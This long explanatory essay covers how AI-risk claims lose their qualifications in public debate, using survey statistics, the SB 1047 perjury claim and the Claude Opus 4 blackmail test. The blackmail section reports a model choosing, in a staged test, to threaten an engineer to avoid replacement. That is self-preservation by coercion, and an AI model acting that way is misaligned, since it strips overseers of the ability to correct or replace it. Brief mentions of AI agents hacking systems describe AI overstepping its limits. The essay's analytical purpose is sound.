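# How arguments about AI risk are simplified in public, and which replies to opposing campaigns have worked

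## The competing accounts of AI risk and who promotes them

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes serious harm. The harms people discuss range from biased hiring software and lost jobs to cyberattacks and human extinction. Specialists argued about them for years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Since then executives, legislators, academics and bloggers have joined in, and in the United States the subject has reached the national news. Participants disagree about how capable AI systems are, how fast they will improve, which harms to address first, and whether governments should slow AI companies down.

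They also compete for an audience, much of which will see only a headline or a post. Four terms help describe that competition.

The paperclip maximiser is a meme, an idea or phrase that people copy from one another and that can change in the copying. In this thought experiment, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a very capable AI destroys humanity because it wants the planet's resources for making paperclips. The journalist Jesse Singal explains in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that people who fear catastrophe tell the story to show that a machine could kill without malice. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, tells it with human bodies as the raw material and puts it first among the scenarios he finds preposterous.

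A frame is the aspect of an issue that a speaker emphasizes. After an OpenAI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) breached a Medicare portal, Korman (2026) emphasized ordinary computer security risks in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* and blamed AI companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" for making them worse. Someone else could frame the same breach as an early loss of control. Sociologists call this rivalry between frames a framing contest. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals. One of the three main contests they describe includes the choice between slowing AI development and speeding it up.

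A narrative is a fuller account of what AI is doing, who is responsible, and what should follow. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, covered all three in a November 2026 post that appears in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. She said that engineers inside the leading companies are warning of catastrophe, that the companies need reining in, and that Congress should pause advanced development and ban superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

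Memetic competition is rivalry among memes for limited attention. The memes repeated most win, and accuracy may have little to do with it. In Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Noah Smith could not say why one resignation in September 2026 drew national attention. He lists five researchers who had already left AI companies with warnings or made similar moves.

The biologist Richard Dawkins coined "meme" in 1976 by analogy with the gene. The analogy is only partly good, because genes mutate by accident while people choose what to repeat and edit it on purpose. According to the essay *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, which is not neutral about the rivals' motives, the people most worried about extinction called their cause "AI safety" until groups with smaller concerns took up the name. They switched to "AI alignment", lost that name too,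 and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky then coined "AI notkilleveryoneism". Each of these changes was deliberate. People also repeat ideas they disagree with, as Pinker's use of the paperclip story shows, so a phrase may be widely copied just because many people oppose it, whereas a widely copied gene has succeeded by definition.

### Five positions

Safety advocates want binding rules or slower development because advanced AI could cause catastrophe. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander writes that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been better than the last at tasks as different as translation and forecasting. He cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80 per cent of the variance in models' benchmark scores. He argues that the same process will produce the next generations. He grants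 that progress will level off eventually, but sees no compelling reason to expect that to happen just short of human ability.

That is a good argument for expecting very capable machines, but concluding that they would cause a catastrophe requires two more premises: that such a machine might pursue goals its makers never intended, and that people could not stop it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend both in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, largely through thought experiments. People in this camp disagree about how likely extinction is and what to do about AI. Yudkowsky puts the chance of extinction near 100 per cent, while Alexander has given figures between one in five and one in three. Ansari wants a ban on superintelligence, whereas Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wants the industry to keep building but more slowly.

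Advocates of light-touch regulation want few rules on AI development, or a single permissive national rule that overrides state laws (preemption). The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the moral case in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), arguing that AI will save lives and that delaying it will therefore cause deaths. Anyone who proposes a slowdown should answer this argument, since the people who would die waiting for a treatment are as real as the victims of an accident. Politicians more often appeal to rivalry between countries. Donald Trump said on 10 September 2026 that the United States would be "in a very bad position" if it did not win at AI, according to Cyprus Mail's *Not AI doom* (2026). Other advocates distrust the state. Dean Ball writes in *2023*, an essay subtitled "Why I am Not a Doomer", that recent US government actions against the AI industry confirmed many of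 the fears he first seriously considered in 2023.

Present-harm critics put bias, labour, surveillance and corporate power before catastrophic risk. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote the best-known statement of this view, *The AI Con* (2025). They argue that chatbots produce fluent text without understanding it. The strength of the position is that it doesn't depend on a forecast, because police forces, employers and benefits offices can do harm with software that exists today. Software that works badly may do more harm than software that works well. Bender also objects to how journalists choose experts. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* takes up her complaint that industry insiders are believed too readily, whether they predict paradise or extinction, while outside critics are put in a "sceptics box".

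A fourth group treats AI as ordinary technology. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare it to electricity and the personal computer, which took decades to reach most workplaces and measurably raise productivity. Firms have to rebuild their routines around a new tool, wait for it to become cheap and reliable, and get past regulators and unions. Self-driving cars, for example, work and have a better safety record than human drivers, yet they have spread much more slowly than their promoters predicted. On this view, governments have time to adapt, and drastic measures are premature.

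Some sceptics accept that AI can do damage but reject the extinction scenarios. Pinker is the most prominent. He voiced doubts in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, and in a statement included in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) he complained that believers start with a couple of assumptions and then throw in "one dubious assumption after another". In September 2026 Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker refused, saying such events "reduce a complex issue to a dichotomy", and answered with his open letter instead. His much longer essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), which followed on 23 November, sets out to separate AI safety from AI doom.

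In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, Shermer (2026) introduced an interview with Pinker through three questions that are a fair guide to Pinker's case.

- What does "superintelligence" mean? Pinker holds that any intelligent system is a mechanism, good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He had made a similar complaint earlier, in an exchange published by Hanania, in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*.
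- Does greater intelligence bring a desire for power? Pinker thinks stories like the paperclip maximiser confuse being clever with wanting to dominate.
- Where do the odds come from? He calls Alexander's percentages "moods with decimal points", a phrase that Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, picked out.

Alexander answers the first of these partly with a joke at Pinker's expense. He cites a 2017 spoof in which Garfinkel and colleagues "proved" that no machine could be larger than a human because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is larger than a person. He also says that in 2022 and 2023 Pinker doubted that language models would get past failures that later models did get past. Pinker concedes some of this. According to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a summary of a report by The Decoder on the Chinese news site IT之家, he admits that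 he underestimated large language models and did not expect such recklessness from the companies.

So Alexander makes the stronger argument on whether machines can become generally more capable. But a chart of rising capability doesn't show whether a more capable machine would seek control. Pinker's essay also has a weak point near the start. He opens with "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote, and remarks that 2027, the forecasters' most likely year, is about six weeks away. But the passage he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030. He does add that the forecasters' median dates were later.

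Alexander and Pinker are closer on policy than their tone suggests. Robbins, writing in a mock Ayn Rand voice, says both want regulation and neither wants a ban. That is roughly right, but their proposals differ. IT之家 reports that Alexander wants an international agreement to slow AI down, while Pinker, who worries about bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained agents, wants careful engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control.

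### Sorting statements with VET

In *VET* (June 2026), the computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris presents a tool for sorting what people say about AI along three dimensions. Valence is how good or bad a speaker thinks AI is, effectiveness is how well the speaker thinks it works, and trajectory is how fast the speaker expects change. Trajectory covers technical progress, adoption and impact on society, which can move at different speeds. Combinations of the three dimensions give four common narratives.

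| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory | Examples from Morris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Positive | Strong | Fast | Andreessen; Sam Altman's "The Gentle Singularity" |
| Doom | Negative | Strong | Fast | Yudkowsky and Soares |
| Denial | Negative | Weak | Slow | Bender and Hanna; Gary Marcus |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow | Narayanan and Kapoor; Rodney Brooks |

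Morris thinks all four accounts exaggerate. She argues that Hype leads people to trust AI too much, and that Doom does too, because it presents the machines as so powerful. Doom also leads people to overrate unlikely events, while Denial discourages them from using tools that work. Normalcy, the mildest of the four, may leave people unprepared. As evidence against it, she cites Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld because it could find large numbers of critical security flaws. She also sees a tension in Denial between calling AI useless and fearing its rapid adoption. There is less tension than she suggests, because present-harm critics worry about bad tools being widely used.

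Two statements from September 2026 illustrate the method. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. This is classified as Doom because it gives AI a negative valence, strong effectiveness and a fast trajectory. A columnist quoted him in Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* and replied that "Autocorrect will not be exterminating humanity", however much electricity and creative work it consumes. That reply is also negative in valence, but it falls under Denial because it treats AI's effectiveness as weak and sees no prospect of the software becoming a mind.

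Both claims fit VET, but the scheme doesn't record the qualifications in Hubinger's, meaning the conditions, probabilities, time limits or limits of scope that restrict a claim. It therefore puts his "above 10 per cent" in the same category as Yudkowsky's near-certainty. VET also doesn't record what a speaker wants done, so an absolute position, one that concedes nothing to the other side and rejects its whole programme, can share a category with a request for better audits.

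Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of the current approach to AI, fits Morris's categories poorly. Morris places him under Denial because Marcus thinks today's methods will never deliver what the companies promise. In September 2026, Marcus commented on a warning by Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, that had just spread worldwide. Marcus thought it exaggerated what AI would do soon, but he also called it a "disconcerting (and plausible)" view of dangerous thinking inside two leading companies, according to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*. His expectation of slow progress matches Denial, but his readiness to take an insider's alarm seriously does not. The danger he points to also lies in how executives and engineers behave, which VET's questions don't directly cover.

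The tool is better for classifying statements than for classifying people. Morris's article lists Amodei under Hype for an essay on AI's benefits and under Doom for signing a warning about extinction. The category names also imply a judgment, since few people would describe their own view as denial or doom.

### From the extinction statement to the midterms

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and Altman, Amodei and hundreds of others signed it. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a state AI safety bill. The AI Futures Project published "AI 2027" in April 2025, and Yudkowsky and Soares published their book that September. In March 2026 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and on 10 April an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house;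 Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes both events. In July OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. Coxon posted his warning on 8 September, and four days later Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for slower development. Around the end of September, companies promised at the White House to police themselves, news broke of a Federal Trade Commission investigation, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman withdrew a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend without limit on elections but may not coordinate with candidates). Shapira lists these events in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. Americans voted in the midterm elections on 3 November.

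### Four kinds of result

Counter-messaging is any communication meant to weaken an opposing campaign, whether by rebutting it, warning people about it early, reframing the issue or exposing its funders. People who say a reply "worked" may mean any of four things.

- Attention: how many people saw or repeated the message. Researchers count articles, views, shares and searches.
- Opinion: what people think about the issue, and its salience, which is how much it matters to them compared with other issues. Surveys measure both. They also show the partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between Democrats and Republicans on one question.
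- Politicians' conduct: what officeholders and candidates say, sponsor, investigate and vote for.
- Law: the statutes, regulations and orders in force, and whether anyone enforces them.

Each step can fail for a different reason. People may hear a message and not believe it. In the week of Coxon's warning, Talking Points Memo noted that critics of AI, mostly left-leaning, were dismissing the warning as another attempt to scare them. People may also agree with a message but care more about rent, in which case politicians lose nothing by ignoring them. Politicians who do act may lack the votes or face a veto. A campaign can also succeed without every step, as when a lobbyist wins a clause in a bill that hardly any voter hears about.

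AI risk drew enormous attention in September 2026, and some politicians responded within days. Barack Obama urged Democrats to focus on the issue and Senator Bernie Sanders began drafting a ban on superintelligence, Noahpinion reports, while Trump resisted calls for a slowdown. Legislation lagged well behind. In early December, Amodei was still setting out what it should contain, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #197*.

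Even a clear change on one of the four measures does not show that a particular message caused it. Showing that requires knowing what would have happened without the message or campaign. Smith offers several explanations for the September surge besides the resignation, including the Hugging Face attack and an AI system's solution of a famous mathematical problem. Amodei cited the same attack and the prospect of AI that improves itself among his reasons for calling for a slowdown. If he would have published his essay without Coxon's post, then the post did not cause it, even though the timing fits.

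Researchers cannot observe what would have happened without a campaign, so they estimate it from a comparison. In an experiment, they show a message to some people at random and compare them with people who did not see it. They cannot do this with a single bill or election, so they compare the outcome with that of a similar state or district, or with the trend before the campaign began. The estimate is less reliable when the comparison is less similar to the case being studied.

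## Tracing how a claim loses its qualifications

Evan Hubinger's extinction warning lost two of its qualifications in a newspaper's summary of its own article. The body of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly reported his figure of more than 10 per cent within the next decade. The bullet points at the top attributed his personal estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and changed the period to "this decade", which cuts the time left from ten years to about four. The article also quoted Jacob Coxon, who had spoken of "the end of the decade", so the writer of the summary probably combined the two warnings.

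Finding such losses takes five steps.

1. Find the first statement. That means the survey question, the test report or the clause of the bill, and not the press release about it.
2. List its qualifications: who is speaking, how likely the event is, by when, under what conditions, and what exactly would happen.
3. Collect retellings in date order, accurate ones included. Note where each writer got the claim, because ten articles that all draw on one document are not a chain.
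4. For each retelling, mark whether each qualification survives, disappears or changes, and whether the change is in the headline or the body.
5. Look for a correction. Note who issued it, and compare its audience with the claim's on one measure, such as views or shares.

A single article can show several outcomes at step 4. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". The headline is also alarming, but it replaces loss of control with extinction, though people could lose control of AI permanently and still be alive. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* has an equally frightening headline, but the article itself is careful. It reports that Hubinger was speaking for himself, that Anthropic had given no official figure,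 and that he considered the risk from current models low.

### Half of AI researchers and the 10 per cent chance

In 2023, people who wanted to show that AI experts were worried often said that half of AI researchers saw a 10 per cent or greater chance of human extinction from AI. The figure comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and got 738 responses, some of them partial.

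Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions. The famous line comes from a question in which respondents estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" as a result of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The question set no time limit for this outcome. The median answer among the 162 people who responded was 10 per cent, so at least half of them gave 10 per cent or more.

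Another 149 people answered a broader version that didn't mention losing control of AI, and their median was only 5 per cent. It should have been at least as high as the first group's, because losing control is just one of the ways AI could cause extinction. AI Impacts suggests that the difference is noise between two random groups, or that people find a specific story more believable than a general one. Either way, anyone repeating the 10 per cent figure needs to say which question it came from.

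The claim has better support elsewhere in the survey than its critics usually acknowledge. AI Impacts also asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes. Of the 559 people who answered, 48 per cent gave at least 10 per cent to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and a quarter gave it zero.

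The claim first lost a qualification in the survey group's own announcement. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* has "human extinction" in the main text and the words about disempowerment in a footnote. A reader complained in the comments that the wording had misled him about what the question covered.

In March 2023, the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin helped retell the claim twice, omitting a different part each time. In their talk "The A.I. Dilemma", they mentioned the inability to control AI but left out disempowerment, so extinction was the only outcome. In a New York Times essay with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, they included disempowerment but not the failure of control. The essay also attributed the answer to more than 700 people, four times as many as had seen the question, and described them as researchers behind the leading AI companies.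 AI Impacts had actually recruited them for their conference papers, regardless of where they worked.

A rebuttal soon circulated. A post preserved as Upcarta's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* correctly points out that only 162 people answered, 81 of whom gave 10 per cent or more. But the post then divides 162 by the 4,271 people contacted and calls the result a response rate of 4 per cent, although most of the people it counts as not responding never saw the question. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains the random assignment of questions in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, and reports that in the 2023 edition an average of 96 per cent of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. The problem with such a small group is imprecision. With 162 answers, a share near one half has a sampling error of roughly 8 percentage points either way.

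Non-response may also have biased the results, since 83 per cent of those contacted in 2022 did not reply. Grace's best evidence against a large bias is that in 2023, respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same 5 per cent median as everyone else. These respondents had little reason to join a survey out of alarm.

AI Impacts has repeated the questions twice. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 edition, covers 2,778 researchers from six publication venues. The group ran the next edition in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026.

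| Edition | Cause in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI advances | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| 2022 | Inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| 2023 | AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2023 | Inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| 2023 | AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| 2024 | All three versions combined | 1,489 | 10% | 18.2% |

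*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave a probability of 10 per cent or higher. So in 2023 "half" still held only for the question about control. By the end of 2024 the median on the general question had doubled to 10 per cent, and 51 per cent of all respondents across the three versions gave at least that much, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The popular line is therefore closer to the truth now than when it became popular, but it is still wrong if it mentions only extinction or implies that researchers agree. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents gave 1 per cent or less and a quarter gave 25 per cent or more. Respondents were also divided on what pace of progress would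 make them most optimistic, with 34 per cent choosing faster, 34 per cent slower and 29 per cent the current pace.

Journalists lost other details from the 2023 edition. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the median of widely scattered guesses as a joint finding. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* called the 5 per cent a mean, but the mean was about three times as high. It also repeated the researchers' slip of writing "greater than 10%" where their chart has "10% or higher". The difference matters more than it seems to, because many people choose exactly 10, a round number.

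The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) is harder to judge. "Superintelligence" is not the survey's term, but the majority the article reported seems to come from the question that told respondents to assume very capable machines, a condition most other outlets omitted.

Academics do this too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), itself a survey of AI experts, mixes results from different editions of AI Impacts' survey. Its date for machines exceeding human performance, 2061, comes from the 2016 edition. Its statement that roughly 40 per cent of respondents saw a chance above 10 per cent of "catastrophic outcomes" appears to come from the 2023 edition, where the figure was 38 per cent.

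The phrase "AI researchers" is also an important qualification. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers when organizers put nearly the same question to an audience at Harvard before a talk on the subject. The median answer was in the 40 to 60 per cent range, compared with 5 per cent among the researchers in 2023. The wording differed slightly, and people who come to an event about extinction are not a random sample. Shortening "people at a Harvard event" to "people at Harvard" would therefore be badly misleading.

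### Claude Opus 4 and the engineer

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a system card, a long report on how the company had tested the model. The programmer Simon Willison quoted its passage about "opportunistic blackmail" on his blog. Testers had asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company. They gave it emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

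Two further conditions are easy to miss. Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmailing the engineer or accepting being replaced. When testers gave it more options, it tended to choose milder ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The much-repeated 84 per cent is the share of runs that ended in blackmail in a version where the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing the model's values.

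The headlines appeared almost at once. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) fairly describes a test result as an "ability". The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* reads as if this had happened to a real employee. Ynetnews' *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* goes further by turning an invented engineer at an invented firm into Anthropic's staff. Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* makes a similar change, though its subheading calls the affair "fabricated".

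Nearly all these outlets restored the missing condition within a few lines. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*, did so in the first sentence of the summary: "in a fictional test". PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* put the 84 per cent in its headline and told readers further down that the figure "requires context". The condition was therefore lost mostly in the headlines. Repeated retelling played little part, because most of the writers were one step from the system card.

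Other outlets kept the qualification in a short version. Notebookcheck used the words "in this narrow setup", and eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced* described "simulated blackmail behavior" in its opening sentence. IBTimes UK's *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test* used two words to keep the test in its headline, but its body overcorrects by telling readers that no ethical alternative was available, when accepting replacement was an ethical option.

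The result is still concerning when the conditions are restored, because Anthropic set out to learn what the model would do under pressure and did. But the conditions limit what anyone can infer about how often such behaviour would occur in an office, where an assistant usually has more than two options and nobody has planted the evidence.

A correction is hard to define here because the articles already contained the facts that their headlines left out, so an editor could only have changed the headline. Some coverage did keep the qualification. Sixteen months later, Financial Express still described the blackmail as something models had done "in simulated environments".

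### Jail for developers under SB 1047

The blackmail headlines and the survey line helped safety advocates, but a claim from 2024 helped their opponents. California state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. Early versions required those developers to submit certifications to a new state office under penalty of perjury.

Perjury in California means wilfully stating something important as true while knowing it is false, either under oath or in a declaration signed under penalty of perjury. It is punishable by two to four years in prison. A developer could therefore have gone to jail under the clause only if the bill covered its model and the person who signed its certification knew the certification was false on an important point.

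In June 2024 the start-up incubator Y Combinator published a letter against the bill, signed by many founders. They warned that software developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate how others might misuse their products. Under the bill, a developer would commit this crime only by lying to the state. The founders kept the punishment but left out the lie, so the offence became making a product that someone else misuses.

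Wiener replied a few weeks later in an open letter to Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He called the claim false, saying that perjury requires a knowing falsehood rather than an honest mistake, that convictions for it are very rare, and that the clause would not make developers criminally liable for harm their models caused. He was right about the wording of the clause. But he was an interested party, so the statute is a better source than his letter, and it supports his opponents slightly more than he acknowledged. California law treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker doesn't know to be true as equivalent to a known falsehood, so a cautious lawyer might reasonably have worried about signing a confident statement about a model that nobody fully understands.

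Opponents could have made that narrower argument accurately, but it would have sounded much less alarming to a founder whose models the bill did not cover.

Legislators removed the perjury penalty in August 2024, before the governor vetoed the bill. People who repeated the jail claim in June were distorting an existing clause, but by September that clause was gone. Wiener wrote his letter before the change, so it could not correct people who still described the clause as part of the bill.

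### How quickly qualifications disappear

A calculation with invented numbers shows how small losses add up. Suppose a claim starts with three qualifications, and each has an 80 per cent chance of surviving any one retelling, independently of the others. The chance that all three survive is 51 per cent after one retelling (0.8³) and about 3.5 per cent after five (0.8¹⁵). Any single qualification survives all five retellings about a third of the time, and about 30 per cent of the time none of the three does. For all three to have an even chance of surviving five retellings, each qualification would need a chance of more than 95 per cent of surviving each retelling.

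This calculation is only an illustration, and its weakest assumption is that each qualification is kept or dropped independently. A headline writer short of space may cut all three at once. If the three were always kept or dropped together, they would survive five retellings a third of the time, nearly ten times as often as in the independent case. The calculation also ignores the details that people add and the possibility that writers go back to the original, which restarts the count.

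In a transmission chain experiment, one person reads a text and passes on a version to the next, and so on, as in the game of telephone. "The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains" (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) used chains of ten people and material on the benefits and harms of triclosan, a disputed antibacterial agent. As people passed the messages on, they became shorter and less accurate, and the messages in different chains grew less alike. People passed on their impressions of the chemical's danger more reliably than the facts, because each speaker adjusted the message to fit existing beliefs.

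In "Bad News Has Wings" (2018), Jagiello and Hills tested whether messages about frightening subjects become more distorted as people pass them on. They gave balanced information about either a dreaded topic or a less frightening one to the first person in each chain of eight. Messages became more negative as they moved along the chain, especially when the topic was dreaded. Showing the original text again to a person near the end of some chains did not undo the shift, which suggests that republishing a source may not repair a distorted claim. Human extinction from AI is plausibly a dreaded topic, but the experiment did not deal with AI.

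In "Message Distortion in Information Cascades" (2019), Ribeiro, Gligorić and West separated the effect of retelling from the effect of brevity. Online workers repeatedly shortened the abstracts of medical papers, each working from the previous summary, while other workers cut the original straight to the final length. Errors accumulated along the chains, and the medical papers' conclusions, the part most people want to repeat, suffered most. But when the intermediate summaries were good, the final version was less distorted than one made directly from the original. A well-written short version by the author may therefore protect a claim better than the full text does.

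A claim can also lose its qualifications before any journalist is involved. Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from British universities with the health research they described and the news stories that followed. Forty per cent of the releases gave readers more direct advice than the research paper had. When a release exaggerated in this way, 58 per cent of the news stories did too, compared with 17 per cent when it didn't. The comparison is observational, and some studies might tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate, but the difference is large enough to be a good reason to check the press release before blaming the newspaper, as the AI Impacts footnote also suggests.

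### Fair compression and distortion

Every headline leaves something out, so a missing qualification isn't proof of bad faith or even of a mistake. A useful test is whether the original author would accept the short version as accurate. Grace, in a quotation carried by OODA Loop, called the "general belief in a non-minuscule risk" more telling than her survey's exact percentage. TIME's *Katja Grace* passes the test easily. It reported that most researchers saw "an at least 5% chance" of extinction "or similarly severe outcomes", which preserves both the threshold and the breadth of the question. Gizmodo's flat 5 per cent chance of extinction doesn't pass. Grace concedes in the FAQ that "risk of extinction" can mislead as shorthand, because some respondents wrote in that they had other disasters in mind.

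The other two claims also have usable short versions that pass the same test. Anthropic would have little reason to object to "in a staged test with few options, Claude Opus 4 often chose blackmail". Wiener could have accepted "developers who knowingly lie in safety certifications could face prosecution", though opponents would not have raised much money with that version.

It is sometimes unclear whether a claim has lost its qualifications. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton says there is a 10 per cent chance that AI could kill everyone, potentially within a decade. It quotes him as saying "It doesn't seem unreasonable to me", which sounds like agreement with someone else's number, though he might well accept the summary.

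Authors are also predictably poor judges of how their work is summarized. They may accept an exaggeration that flatters their work and reject a fair summary that embarrasses them. It helps to ask them whether the short version is accurate, not whether they like it, and to put the same question to a well-informed opponent. If the two disagree, the missing words matter if restoring them would lead a typical reader to a different conclusion. Restoring "fictional" to the blackmail story would do so, but restoring the precise number of people who answered a survey question often would not.

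The procedure most often goes wrong when people use it only on their opponents. Anyone who looks for distorted versions of a rival's claim will find some, because a popular claim has thousands of retellings. An industry lobbyist could fill a page with blackmail headlines, and a safety advocate could fill another with founders predicting jail, but neither page would show which side is more careless. People can avoid this by choosing the sample before reading it, for example the first twenty articles that a news search returns for one claim from each side, and reporting how many kept the qualifications. Ideally, the person marking the articles can't see who published them.

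Another common error is tracing a claim to the wrong source, especially when several claims share a number. NDTV's article also cites a 10 per cent estimate from more than 270 experts, but it was for the chance of over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years if safeguards don't improve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Someone who traced either figure back to a question about extinction would wrongly conclude that the claim had been distorted.

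Showing that a claim lost its qualifications doesn't show that it is false. A critic who debunked the "half of researchers" claim in 2023 and didn't check later surveys would now be wrong about what most respondents to these surveys think.

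## Working out why absolute positions spread

Editors who cut "in a fictional test" from their headlines on the Claude Opus 4 story made them both shorter and more frightening, so it is hard to tell which change attracted readers. Readers may simply notice frightening or angry words. Speakers may also drop caveats to show which side they are on, and opposing camps may push each other into overstatement that neither wants.

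How to reply depends on why absolute positions spread. If people respond mainly to vivid words, a writer can be vivid and still include the probability, as in "a one in ten chance that AI kills us all". But better wording won't achieve much if people treat every concession as help for the enemy.

### Alarming words and attention

Psychologists have tested the first explanation on millions of posts and headlines, but none of the main studies dealt with AI.

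*Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017) analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. It classed a word as "moral-emotional" if it appeared in both a dictionary of moral words and a dictionary of emotional words, as "hate" does. Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with 19 per cent more retweets for gun control, 17 per cent for same-sex marriage and 24 per cent for climate change, after adjustment for factors such as the author's number of followers. On gun control and climate change, the association was stronger among users who shared the author's politics.

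Negative language was not always associated with more sharing. In the tweets about same-sex marriage, each positive moral-emotional word was associated with 92 per cent more retweets, and each negative one with 13 per cent fewer. Sad words were associated with less sharing on all three topics, so a resigned post about the end of humanity may be shared less than an angry one.

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced the original study's results using its tweets. But in six other collections of tweets, on subjects from COVID-19 to Brexit, moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in only two, and one of those effects disappeared when they added the original study's controls. They then counted the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet. This meaningless count was a better predictor than moral-emotional words in five of the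 six collections, perhaps because longer tweets contain more of everything.

In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, Brady, Rathje and colleagues later repeated the test on 849,266 messages and found the association again. This time they committed to their analysis in advance, which answers the criticism that researchers can choose whichever analysis works. The result doesn't show that the words cause the sharing, because people may use angrier words about events that would have spread anyway.

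Mentioning opponents seems to affect sharing more than moral language does. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021), Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden analysed 2.73 million Facebook and Twitter posts by US news outlets and members of Congress. Each word referring to the other political side was associated with 67 per cent higher odds of sharing on average. The increase ranged from 29 per cent for tweets by conservative outlets to 180 per cent for tweets by Republicans in Congress. Moral-emotional words were associated with increases of 5 to 17 per cent, which supports the earlier finding but suggests a smaller effect.

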